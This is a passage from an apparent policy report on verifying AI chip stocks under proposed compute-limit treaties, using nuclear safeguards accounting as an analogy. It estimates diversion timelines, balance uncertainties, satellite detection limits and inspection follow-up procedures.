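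Greenpeace International's *Leak of Radioactive Liquor in the Feed Clarification Cell at BNG THORP* (2006) adds that staff often completed the safeguards audit long after a batch had passed through the plant, sometimes months later, and accuses managers of putting production first. Greenpeace has long opposed reprocessing, but the dates in the operator's own inquiry support both criticisms.

### How soon could diverted chips do harm?

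For chips, the equivalent of the time needed to build a bomb is the time needed to do a prohibited amount of computing. With 16-bit arithmetic and the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s perform about 3.4 × 10^23 operations a day, so they reach 10^24 in about three days and 10^25 in a month.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit unmonitored training runs to 10^22 operations and any new run to 10^24. It would also prohibit more than 10^23 operations of further training on models that predate the agreement. The table shows how quickly diverted H100s would reach each limit.

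| Diverted H100s | 10^22 | 10^23 | 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

These times could be shorter. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization in their estimates, which would let 10,000 H100s reach 10^24 operations in 28 hours. They also report that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that took three days to train this year would take one day next year. This trend is one reason they want to restrict research as well as chips.

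If somebody diverted 10,000 H100s just after one of the draft's 90-day register updates and started using them immediately, they could perform 3 × 10^25 operations before the next update. That is thirty times the limit for a new model and more than seven times the computing that Scher and colleagues estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

A diverter would first have to move and install the chips, which gives inspectors more time. But inspectors also need time to close the balance and respond. The longest useful interval is therefore:

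interval = installation time + computing time − time to close the balance − time to respond

Suppose that it takes 30 days to install 10,000 chips, five days to close the balance and 14 days to arrange an inspection. The interval can then be at most 30 + 3 − 5 − 14, or 14 days. If the diverter has a hall ready and needs only a week for installation, the answer is −9 days, so no schedule of counts would be fast enough. With the same one-week installation, the longest interval for 1,000 chips would be 17 days, and for 100 chips about nine months. (All these delays are assumptions.)

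A yearly count could still deter the diversion of 10,000 chips if the owner feared the consequences of discovery. It would also limit how long the diverter could use them. But it could not undo the training run, because the diverter could already have copied the finished model elsewhere. Stopping the run before it finished would require a signal within hours or days of the chips' disappearance.

### Yearly counts, monthly books and daily check-ins

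Inspectors could combine three checks. They could physically count the chips once a year. The operator could close its books each month and compare them with those of its suppliers and repair firms. Each chip could send a daily signed, timed reply of the kind already described. The table compares the three checks for the earlier example of an operator with 100,000 chips.

| | Yearly physical count | Monthly book closing | Daily check-in |
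|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $600,000 | $120,000 | $50,000–250,000, plus investigations |
| Chips affected by late records at cut-off | About 200, or 0.5% of the year's movements | About 200, or 7% of the month's | About 200, or twice the day's |
| Likely false alarms | 100 chips missed in the first search | Mostly late paperwork | 500 silent chips a day |
| Business secrets at risk | Size and layout of the halls | Purchases, failure rates and expansion plans | When the operator switches halls on or off |
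| Longest wait for a signal | A year | A month, if the records are honest | About a day |

The costs are based on $6 per chip for the physical count and 100 hours of office work a month at $100 an hour. The yearly check-in cost per chip is CSIS's yearly estimate for the landmark servers divided by five million chips.

Late records become a bigger problem as the interval shrinks. The operator's purchases, repairs and retirements involve about 38,000 chip movements a year, or 104 a day. If records are two days late on average, about 200 chips will be recorded in the wrong place whenever the books close. That hardly matters in a yearly balance, but it would overwhelm a daily one, much as fluctuations in the equipment do at a reprocessing plant. Check-ins avoid most of this problem for installed chips because they do not depend on delivery records.

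The false-alarm figure for check-ins assumes that each chip has a 0.5 percent chance of missing a day's check-in for an innocent reason. If these failures were independent, waiting for three missed days in a row would reduce the alarms to about five a year. But maintenance can stop a whole hall of chips from checking in for a week. Three days is also long enough for 10,000 stolen chips to reach the prohibited level.

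The waiting time should therefore depend on how many chips are silent. If 10,000 go silent at once, inspectors should ask for an explanation the same day and visit if they do not get one. For 1,000 they could wait a week, and for 100 until the next monthly closing. They should apply these limits to the country's total, since a diverter could otherwise take 100 chips from each of 100 sites. Operators could announce maintenance in advance, and inspectors could occasionally visit a silent hall to check that the chips are still there.

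Operators are likely to object more to revealing business secrets than to the cost. At Tokai, the IAEA had continuing trouble getting process information because it was often considered proprietary. A check-in does not need to reveal what a chip is computing, but a daily record of active chips could show a competitor when a company was expanding or had shut down a hall. A computer at the site could send inspectors only the number of silent chips and keep the individual replies under seal unless there was an alarm. Inspectors would need to verify the software on that computer because the operator would have physical access to the machine.

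Monthly book closings are worth adding to the draft treaty's 90-day updates because they cost little and provide a regular series for Page's test, which can detect slow theft. But they only compare records with other records, so inspectors would still need the physical count to check whether the records are accurate.

All three checks would miss a prohibited run on chips that never left their racks. Ten thousand declared H100s could exceed 10^24 operations in three days while responding to every check-in. Inspectors would have to monitor what the chips were computing to catch that.

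## How many missing chips could a national balance reveal?

Imagine a country that starts the year with 1,000,000 AI chips, receives 400,000, exports 50,000 and destroys 30,000 under certificate. Its books should then show 1,320,000. The smallest loss that a year-end count could reveal depends on how accurately the country knows each of those figures. (The country is invented, the error figures are assumptions, and every chip is an H100 to keep the arithmetic simple.)

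### With complete records

Suppose first that every chip has a serial number in a register and that an inspector has certified every destruction. Each line of the balance would still contain small errors.

| Line | Chips | Standard deviation | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000,000 | 100 | Duplicate or wrong entries in the register |
| Receipts | 400,000 | 110 | Deliveries recorded late |
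| Exports | 50,000 | 15 | Shipments recorded late |
| Certified destruction | 30,000 | 30 | Certificates with the wrong serial number |
| Closing count | 1,320,000 | 400 | A miss rate of 0.1 percent, uncertain by 0.03 points |
| **Combined** | | **430** | |

The figure for receipts assumes that records are two days late on average. At the cut-off, about 2,200 chips would then have been removed from the sender's records but not yet added to the receiver's, and a list of goods in transit would account for all but about 5 percent of them.

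By the 3.29-sigma rule, inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 1,400 chips, or 0.1 percent of the stock. They would expect an honest count to fall about 1,320 chips short, so they would raise an alarm only if the shortfall exceeded about 2,020.

The closing count accounts for 87 percent of the variance, so improving it first would be the best use of money. A national count at the $6 per chip assumed earlier costs about $8 million. Searching again for the 1,320 or so chips it missed would take perhaps an hour per chip and cost about $130,000 in all. If the second search found about 95 percent of them, the standard deviation of the whole balance would fall to about 160 chips and the detectable loss to about 500. Late deliveries and register errors would then be the largest sources of variance, and staff could check these one serial number at a time.

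### When broken chips leave no record

Suppose that owners also throw away failed chips without telling anyone. The inspectorate has no certificates for these chips, so it assumes that 2 percent of the opening stock disappears this way each year, give or take 0.5 percentage points. It therefore expects the balance to be short by another 20,000 chips, with a standard deviation of 5,000.

That one assumption raises the combined standard deviation from 430 chips to about 5,020, and the detectable loss from 1,400 chips to about 16,500. Inspectors would raise an alarm only if the gap exceeded about 29,500 chips.

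Half a percentage point may also be optimistic. Avellar and Grunewald's figure of 0.45 percent a year, cited earlier, came from 1,056 chips. At that rate, a group that size has only about five failures a year, so chance alone would make a one-year estimate uncertain by about 0.2 percentage points, or 2,000 chips in a stock of a million.

Attrition also includes working chips that owners retire when better ones arrive. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia AI chip at three to six years. If a country's purchases had doubled every year, about 14 percent of its stock would reach the end of its life in a given year if chips lasted three years, but less than 2 percent would if they lasted six. An inspectorate that had to guess the lifespan could misjudge the number of chips retired that year by more than 100,000.

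Waiting for more balances does not help, because a wrong attrition rate is a systematic error. If the true rate is 1.5 percent and inspectors allow 2 percent, a diverter can take 5,000 chips a year from a stock of a million, or 25,000 over five years, and every balance will close as expected.

Inspectors could estimate attrition better by following a random sample. If they tracked 10,000 chips for a year and about 200 failed, they would know the rate to within 0.14 percentage points, and the detectable loss would fall to about 4,800 chips. But the owner would have to show inspectors each dead chip in the sample, or they would mistake thefts for failures. Owners might as well then show them every dead chip. Examining 20,000 boards at the $25 each assumed earlier would cost $500,000 a year, the price of 16 H100s, and would bring the detectable loss back down to about 1,400 chips. At that cost,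 there seems to be little reason for any agreement to rely on an assumed rate.

### When nobody counted the opening stock

In the first year of an agreement, the figure of 1,000,000 would be an estimate based on what chip makers say they sold and what owners say they have. If that estimate had a standard deviation of 5 percent, or 50,000 chips, the detectable loss would be about 165,000 chips.

Comparing Epoch AI's estimates with Nvidia's own figures gives some idea of how accurate such an estimate could be. Nvidia's chief executive said that the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model, which divides Nvidia's revenue by estimated prices, gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. It was about 8 percent too high for Hopper and 15 percent too low for Blackwell, but only 2 percent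 too low for the total.

Other estimates are less certain. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its 90 percent intervals run from about two thirds of the central estimate to about 1.5 times that estimate. With that much uncertainty, an estimate of the country's million chips would have a standard deviation of roughly 250,000. The balance could then miss the loss of 800,000 chips.

The estimate of the opening stock affects only the first balance, because each later balance starts from the previous year's closing count. But chips that a state hides before the first count leave no gap in later balances, so inspectors have to investigate the initial declaration separately.

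The best way to reduce the uncertainty is to replace the estimate with a list of serial numbers. Suppose makers' records show a million chips sold into the country, and owners declare 960,000 of them. The other 40,000 may be abroad, scrapped or hidden. If tracing each one took an hour of labour, the work would cost $4 million, about the price of 130 H100s. If investigators explained nine tenths of them, they would have 4,000 specific chips left to ask about, rather than an estimate with an uncertainty of 50,000. A list for one country would miss chips sold to a neighbouring country and smuggled in, so the lists would have to cover every country where the makers sell.

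The table compares the three versions of the balance.

| What the inspectorate has | Largest uncertainty | Detectable loss | Share of the books | Best improvement | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records | Closing count | 1,400 | 0.1% | Search again for missed chips | $130,000 |
| An assumed attrition rate | Attrition | 16,500 | 1.3% | Certify every destruction | $500,000 a year |
| An estimated opening stock | Opening stock | 165,000 | 13% | Trace makers' serial numbers | $4 million, once |

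### How many chips are there in the world?

The most complete public estimates of AI chip sales come from Epoch AI. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. The earlier *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million.

The total has grown a great deal since. According to You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were sold that year. Sales 2.5 times as large in 2026 would bring the total to a little over 50 million by the end of the year. (This is an extrapolation.)

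In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI's data to ask how much computing power could be hidden. They count 20.2 million chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

The unit here is almost certainly the H100-equivalent, although the paper calls them chips. The total matches Epoch AI's 20 million H100-equivalents. The Chinese share matches too. It is 5.5 percent of the total, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power. Their share of the physical chips would be larger, because many of their chips are weaker. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports on a later Epoch AI study that used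 customs records to find where chips ended up. China had about 18 percent of the chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power. (That study covers location, not ownership, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* explains that it includes chips China makes itself.)

Confusing the units can cause large errors. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, which together equal 2 million H100s in computing power. An accountant who read the second figure as a number of chips would look for 1.2 million chips that never existed. Similarly, Nvidia's chief executive spoke of 6 million Blackwell processors, but he was counting dies, and each chip has two.

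### Why an untraced chip is not a missing one

Epoch AI gets the 4.5 million by starting with sales and dividing them among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. A chip is "untraced" when that evidence doesn't tie it to one of the large companies on the list, though its owner may know exactly where it is. The 4.5 million isn't the world's MUF, because MUF requires a physical count of the world's chips, which nobody has done.

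Conversely, a traced chip may be missing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, but not where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified the data centres for only 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large data centres. *AI Chip Owners* excludes smuggled chips from its figure for China, so it counts them under the company or category of their first buyer.

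The delay between a chip's sale and its use could alone produce a gap as large as the untraced total. Makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server manufacturer, and installation can take months more. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to go into service, or 12 million if they take six. That would leave between 4 and 8 million sold but not yet running.

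The sales data also leave out retirements and begin only in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other makers. Epoch AI argues that this matters little, because sales have grown so fast that the last two years make up most of the computing power. That is a good reason to leave old chips out of an estimate of capacity, but a register of serial numbers would need to include them, or they would turn up later as a surplus.

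Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They offer this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. It is a reasonable first guess, but it assumes that all the traced chips are where their owners say they are. The limit is also very high compared with the largest known data centre that Epoch AI listed in 2026, which was equivalent to about 700,000 H100s, although Epoch AI finds that the record has been doubling every seven months.

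If a world balance had the same percentage errors as the invented country, and every country shared them, complete records could reveal a loss as small as about 20,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents. The smallest detectable loss would rise to 250,000 if attrition were assumed, and to 2.5 million if the opening stock were estimated. Independent errors in each country would partly cancel, so the true figures could be lower.

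### What would a significant quantity of chips be?

For plutonium, the significant quantity follows from physics and manufacturing losses. No number of chips has the same standing, because a small number can do the work of a large one if it runs for longer. An agreement would have to choose a prohibited amount of computing and a time in which a diverter might complete it:

significant quantity = prohibited operations / (operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds available)

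An H100 at the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that limit the size of training runs. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 10^24 operations, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* sets it at 10^25. *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre both prohibit runs above 10^27 operations and require a licence for smaller clusters, based on speed.

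| Proposal | Prohibited run | H100s needed in 90 days | H100s needed in a year | Cluster that needs monitoring or a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 325 | 80 | More than 16 H100s |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 | 3,250 | 800 | Not specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 325,000 | 80,000 | About 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 325,000 | 80,000 | About 1,000 H100s |

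The proposed significant quantities therefore vary by a factor of a thousand. For comparison, Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Ten thousand H100s would need about four years to repeat that run.

The number of chips a diverter needs also depends on how often inspectors count, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a weapon. If they count once a year, a diverter may have a year to use the chips, and 800 are enough to reach 10^25 operations. If they count every quarter, the diverter needs 3,250. The detectable loss would stay at about 1,400 chips, since most of the error comes from the closing count. A quarterly balance with complete records could therefore enforce a limit of 10^25 operations, but a yearly one could not unless staff searched again for the chips they had missed.

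A limit of 10^27 would be much easier to enforce, since even a balance with assumed attrition could detect the loss of 80,000 chips. No version of the balance here could enforce a limit of 10^24. A second search lowers the detectable loss to 500 chips, but a diverter needs only 325 chips for 90 days to reach that limit. Scher and colleagues would have to rely on daily check-ins, guards and whistleblowers to catch losses too small for the balance to detect.

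### What could satellites find instead?

A balance is most useful for detecting losses that other methods would miss. If a satellite could find any hidden data centre with more than 1,000 chips, a balance that could detect only losses of 1,400 or more would add little.

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed how a hidden facility's size affects the chance of finding it, and concluded that inspectors could find most data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was trying to hide them. A data centre of that size uses about 10 megawatts and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs large cooling equipment, which is conspicuous on such a small building. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do.

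A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling units that look like those on a hospital or a supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning. Facilities that small are also hard to identify from electricity records, because millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much power as 100 H100s. By contrast, an earlier study cited by Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check them all.

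The figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. A program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four is a small number, and intelligence agencies may find more than the program did. However, the data centres in the sample were not hidden, and ones that a state deliberately hides may be harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberate concealment could work even for 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though it would be difficult at the upper end.

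| Method | Smallest number of H100s it could reliably reveal |
|---|---|
| Balance with complete records and a second search | 500 |
| Balance with complete records | 1,400 |
| Satellites, if nobody hides the facility | About 10,000 |
| Balance with assumed attrition | 16,500 |
| Satellites, if the state hides the facility | Possibly more than 100,000 |
| Balance with an estimated opening stock | 165,000 |

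A balance that assumes its attrition rate is thus no better than a satellite at revealing one unconcealed site. It still has an advantage if the diverter spreads the chips across many small buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. A satellite might miss all of them, but the national total would be short by the same number of chips wherever they were. The shortfall would also include diverted chips stored in a warehouse with the power off.

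Inspectors would have to combine the two approaches to establish the opening stock. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if an agreement tracked every new chip successfully, inspectors would have to search for hidden facilities only once, when a country joined. The balance is weakest at that point and can't detect any undeclared chips, so inspectors would have to find them using satellites, sales records and informants.

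### Why the number keeps falling

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that limits must come down as algorithms improve, but do not say how fast. Better chips reduce the number needed further, because each one does more. The table starts with the 3,250 H100s needed to reach 10^25 operations in 90 days. It uses the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms that Scher and colleagues report and assumes, for illustration, that the speed of a new chip doubles every two years.

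| Years later | Chips needed, with better algorithms | Chips needed, with better algorithms and chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,250 | 3,250 |
| 1 | 1,080 | 770 |
| 2 | 360 | 180 |
| 3 | 120 | 40 |

At this rate, a balance that can detect a loss of 1,400 chips would be accurate enough for about seven months, and one that can detect a loss of 500 would be accurate enough for about 16 months. That improvement in counting would add only about nine months, so a treaty that relied on chip balances for many years would also need something like the research restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose.

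The number would fall more slowly if the inspectors' goal were to keep a hidden project behind the leading laboratories. Those laboratories' largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, so a diverter would need more computing power each year to catch up. But the strictest proposals would stop the leaders' large training runs too, so this would help little under them.

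If a state leaves 5 percent of its chips out of its opening declaration and its declared stock then doubles, the hidden chips fall to about 2.5 percent of the total. They can still do as much computing as before, and better algorithms make them more dangerous each year until they wear out.

### The same comparison for plutonium

The nuclear plants described earlier offer a rough standard for judging these results. For chips, the table treats 3,250 H100s as the significant quantity and a year's receipts as the throughput.

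| Balance | Detectable loss | Share of a year's throughput | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fuel plant | 6.6 kg | 1.7% | 0.8 |
| Large reprocessing plant, as in Burr and colleagues | 79 kg | 1.0% | 10 |
| Chips, complete records | 1,400 chips | 0.35% | 0.4 |
| Chips, assumed attrition | 16,500 chips | 4.1% | 5 |
| Chips, estimated opening stock | 165,000 chips | 41% | 51 |

As a share of throughput, the chip balance is about three times as sensitive as the large plutonium plant's if records are complete, but only about a quarter as sensitive if it relies on an assumed attrition rate, even though every chip has a serial number. If the significant quantity were the 325 H100s implied by Scher and colleagues' limit, the smallest detectable loss would be more than four significant quantities even with complete records.

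Uncertainty in a chip balance grows with the stock, because even a country that bought no chips for a year would still have to locate a million existing ones and account for an unknown number that had failed. At a large reprocessing plant, uncertainty grows instead with the amount of plutonium that passes through, because staff measure the flows imperfectly. Finished items in a sealed store add almost nothing.

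## What should follow when a balance does not close?

A national balance that can reveal 1,400 missing chips will sometimes raise an alarm when no chips are missing. How confident inspectors should be that an alarm indicates diversion depends on how common diversion is.

Suppose one balance in a hundred conceals a diversion, and the test has the usual 95 percent detection probability and 5 percent false-alarm rate. An alarm then raises the chance of diversion from 1 percent to about 16 percent, so only about one alarm in six is real, as in the earlier nuclear example.

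Each alarm multiplies the odds of diversion by 95/5, or 19. A second, independent test multiplies them by 19 again if it also raises an alarm, and divides them by 19 if it does not.

| Chance of diversion beforehand | After one alarm | After a second, independent alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 27% |
| 1% | 16% | 78% |
| 10% | 68% | 98% |

The last column assumes that the two tests share no errors, but a recount by the same staff would probably miss the same locked storeroom. The factor of 19 applies only to a loss of 3.29σ. If the diverter took just 1σ, an alarm would raise a 1 percent suspicion to only about 5 percent.

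### Ten false alarms a year

An inspectorate with 200 accounting zones, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate per year, should expect about ten false alarms a year even if nobody is cheating. If 1 percent of the zones concealed a diversion, they would produce about two real alarms.

Inspectors could avoid this by raising the alarm line, but they would then miss more real losses. To keep the chance of any false alarm across the country at 5 percent, they would have to raise each zone's line from 1.645σ to about 3.47σ. Their chance of detecting a 3.29σ loss in one zone would fall from 95 to 43 percent.

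It is better to accept the ten alarms and make the first response cheap. If an independent recount has the same error rates as the first test, it will clear all but about one false alarm every two years, and still confirm about 1.8 of the two diversions. (These figures assume independent zones. A faulty batch of labels could set off many alarms together.)

### From a discrepancy to the Security Council

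The IAEA also starts with small steps. The paragraph numbers in the table refer to its model safeguards agreement.

| Step | Legal basis | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy | Routine inspection | Records disagree with each other or with what inspectors saw, and inspectors ask why |
| Possible anomaly | Evaluation of the balance | The MUF is large enough that diversion might explain it |
| Statements to the state | Paragraph 90 | The IAEA reports open discrepancies and the MUF it has verified, usually within about 60 days |
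| Special inspection | Paragraph 73 | Inspectors seek access beyond their routine visits |
| Call for urgent action | Paragraph 18 | The Board of Governors, the IAEA's executive body, tells the state to take an essential step |
| Finding | Paragraph 19 | The Board concludes that the agency cannot verify that there was no diversion |
| Report | Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute | The Board informs the IAEA's members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly |

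The IAEA counts a refusal of access as a possible anomaly too, so an operator cannot avoid the later steps by keeping inspectors out.

Under paragraph 19, the agency does not have to prove diversion. *Reflections on the Meaning of "Diversion" and "Non-compliance"* (Carlson, 2022) says the negotiators expected few real cases to be clear-cut. The Board must weigh the assurance that other safeguards provide and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. Carlson argues that the Board should then apply the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in international fact-finding, and find against the state only if diversion is more likely than not. In the example above, two independent alarms meet that standard, but one alarm falls well short of it.

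According to an IAEA booklet, the Board's duty to report also applies when technical circumstances prevent verification. Taken literally, this could require the Board to report every large reprocessing plant, because no annual balance there can rule out a loss of 8 kg. The Board can avoid that absurd result by giving weight to seals, cameras and inspections, but then the rule does not specify how large a MUF is too large.

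The Board has decided that special inspections should take place "in rare occasions only". The Washington Institute argues that the phrase describes how seldom they should be necessary and does not justify avoiding a necessary one.

By 2022 the IAEA had found six states in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. It made no such finding against South Korea in 2004 or Egypt a little later, although both had failed to declare nuclear material or activities and the IAEA Board considered the breaches very serious. Goldschmidt, who had earlier run the IAEA's safeguards department, asked in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) whether the two had been in non-compliance and, if so, why the Board had not told the Security Council. Carlson attributes the two failures to causes such as poor training and weak national oversight, which may justify the leniency. But the Board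 has never defined non-compliance, so other states cannot predict how it would treat them.

### What Euratom can do that the IAEA cannot

Euratom has direct power over companies. Under the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), its inspectors have access at all times to the places, data and people they need. If anyone opposes an inspection, the European Commission applies to the President of the EU's Court of Justice for an order to enforce it, and the President must decide within three days. When delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards.

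The Commission can also penalise an operator with a warning, the loss of financial or technical help, up to four months under outside management, or the removal of nuclear material. An appeal suspends the penalty unless the Court orders otherwise. If a government fails to end a breach by the Commission's deadline, the Commission can take the government straight to the Court. The IAEA has no equivalent court and cannot put a company under outside management.

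A case at Dounreay in Scotland shows how quickly this can work. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992* (1992) concerns a plant that recovered uranium from scrap. Staff finished a stocktaking on 30 November 1991 and found an unacceptably high MUF. Four days later, the operator withdrew the plant's permission to run. Inspectors found unrecorded transfers, unmeasured tanks and material that staff had left out of the inventory. Staff then washed out the plant and took stock again by 3 February 1992, and the remaining gap was not significantly different from zero.

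The Commission found no diversion but still issued a formal warning, because the plant had broken record-keeping rules. Such a violation seems a sound basis for a penalty, because an inspector can prove that a transfer went unrecorded even if the cause of a gap stays uncertain.

However, legal powers do not guarantee speed. Inspectors complained for years about B30, a store for spent fuel at Sellafield in England, which Nuclear Engineering International describes as holding about 1.3 tonnes of plutonium. Poor visibility and high radiation kept them from checking its contents properly. In *Nuclear safeguards* (2004), the European Commission gave the British authorities until 1 June 2004 to submit a plan. The Commission found the reply unsatisfactory and decided to go to the Court of Justice, according to its *Summary of the activities carried out during 2004 and 2005* (2006).

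### Two years at Cadarache

At Cadarache in southern France, Euratom took about two years to settle a gap in a plutonium account. The European Commission's *Euratoms sikkerhedskontrols virksomhed i 2002* (2003), the Danish text of its annual safeguards report, describes an "unacceptable" MUF that the yearly inventory check found at a plant run by the French fuel company Cogema. It does not give the quantity in kilograms. Cogema suggested possible causes, began remeasuring poorly defined material, and reviewed its bookkeeping and the accuracy of its instruments. The material stayed at the plant so that Cogema could re-establish the quantities.

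The same report concluded that Euratom had found no evidence of diversion anywhere in 2002, as a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2004). The two statements are compatible, because finding no evidence of diversion does not establish that all the material is present.

Euratom reported high MUF values at Cadarache again in 2003. News came in September 2004 that Euratom had recently accepted Cogema's explanation. Lyman summarises that explanation as differences between the operator's and inspectors' measurements, plus poor accounting for old material. He asks why old material should have caused a problem only in 2002.

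ASN, the French nuclear safety authority, said that the site's owner, the French Atomic Energy Commission, had known since June 2009 that the Cadarache glove boxes held more powder than estimated. ASN suspended the dismantling on 14 October. The owner replied that Euratom's inspectors had recognised the discrepancy on 23 June, according to World Nuclear News' *Plutonium cleanup suspended after mix-up*. Unrecorded powder may have contributed to the gap in 2002, in which case the explanation that Euratom accepted was incomplete.

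### Do inspectors wait too long?

Lyman accuses the IAEA of being reluctant to treat unresolved gaps as violations, so that some stay open for years or even decades. The Tokai fuel plant supports this, since PNC cleaned out the powder there only after a campaign group had publicized the problem.

But most gaps have innocent causes, and inspectors who make a false accusation can lose the cooperation they depend on. The team that designed the safeguards at Rokkasho called "open and full cooperation" the most important factor in its success, but Lyman infers from that remark that such a system would probably fail against a hostile state.

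An episode at Thorp before the leak shows the risks of both accusing early and waiting. In 2001 the Commission learned that the operator's samples were biased. The plant's data showed a significant shortage, but tests traced it to systematic errors, and the corrected figures met international standards. An early accusation would have been wrong. However, the plant kept operating until a planned check in April 2002, about ten months later, and that delay would have helped anyone who was diverting material.

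Inspectors can investigate quickly without accusing anyone. If the chance of diversion is 16 percent, a measure is worth taking when letting a real diversion continue would do at least five times as much harm as applying the measure to an honest operator. A recount easily meets that condition, but trade sanctions probably do not and should wait for stronger evidence.

### Following up missing chips

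The first steps take even less effort for chips, because inspectors can match the serial lists to learn which chips to look for. The table gives an illustrative timetable for 1,000 missing H100s, counted from the day the books close. It compares each step with the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which comes closest to providing the necessary powers.

| Step | Deadline | What the draft treaty offers | What negotiators still have to settle |
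|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the serial numbers in the owner's records | Day 2 | A register, with serial numbers "where available" | How to trace older chips without a recorded number |
| Ask suppliers, repair firms and recyclers for their records | Day 5 | Notice and approval of transfers | How fast a foreign company must answer |
| Recount the zone | Day 10 | Continuing access to monitored facilities | Who does the search and who pays |
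| Make a challenge inspection | Day 14 | Challenge inspections, among other ways to locate chips | How many missing chips justify one |
| Treat the remaining chips as diverted | Day 21 | Sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, disruption of a dangerous project | Which response fits an unexplained loss |

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a place that inspectors choose because they suspect something. The place could be a warehouse belonging to the owner or an undeclared building.

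In an invented example, the owner's records explain 820 of the 1,000 missing numbers, other companies' records explain 90, and the recount finds 75 chips, which leaves 15 missing. The IAEA leaves unmatched shipments out of its notices to states if they are below about 0.002 significant quantities, or 16 grams of plutonium. The same fraction of 3,250 H100s would be six chips. An agreement could use a similar limit, so that inspectors would investigate if 15 chips were missing but only list them if four were. The list would have to carry over from month to month, or a thief could take four chips each month without prompting an investigation.

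The timetable should depend on how many chips are missing. A thousand H100s can reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about a month, so a three-week timetable is already slow if the chips disappeared well before the books closed. Ten thousand can reach it in three days, so inspectors should start every step at once and visit the same day if they get no explanation. If 100 are missing, the owner could have until the next monthly closing to complete the first three steps.

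Other proposals would help with particular steps. Baker's scheme, in which inspectors pick chip identifiers and ask to see those chips, would suit the recount. The global registry in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would supply the sellers' and buyers' records. But the draft by Scher and colleagues does not require anyone to close a balance, so it sets no consequence for failing to close one.

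The governing council would also have a conflict of interest, since the United States and China would be its first members and one of them might own the missing chips. If the council had to agree before the chips counted as diverted, the accused state could block the decision. Counting them as diverted automatically after a deadline would prevent that, but if both states had to agree to lift the finding, the accuser could keep it in place after the chips turned up. The treaty's technical body should therefore lift the finding as soon as inspectors have authenticated the chips or confirmed their destruction.

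### Who has to prove what?

Carlson writes that when a state fails to declare material under IAEA safeguards, the IAEA starts by presuming that this may be part of a diversion, and the state has to show otherwise. The IAEA does not have to find a weapon or discover what the state did with the material, because its model agreement covers diversion "for purposes unknown".

That division of the burden suits chips well. An owner can settle the matter by producing the chip, while an inspector can hardly prove that it is nowhere in the country. But an honest owner may be unable to produce a chip that burned or was stolen. The owner should therefore have to prove where the chip is, and the inspectorate should have to prove misconduct before anyone is punished.

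Counting a chip as diverted would then mean that inspectors assume somebody is using it for prohibited work and plan their search accordingly. The owner might have to stop receiving new chips until the case closed, a restriction the inspectorate could easily lift if it had made a mistake.

### Correcting errors without rewarding delay

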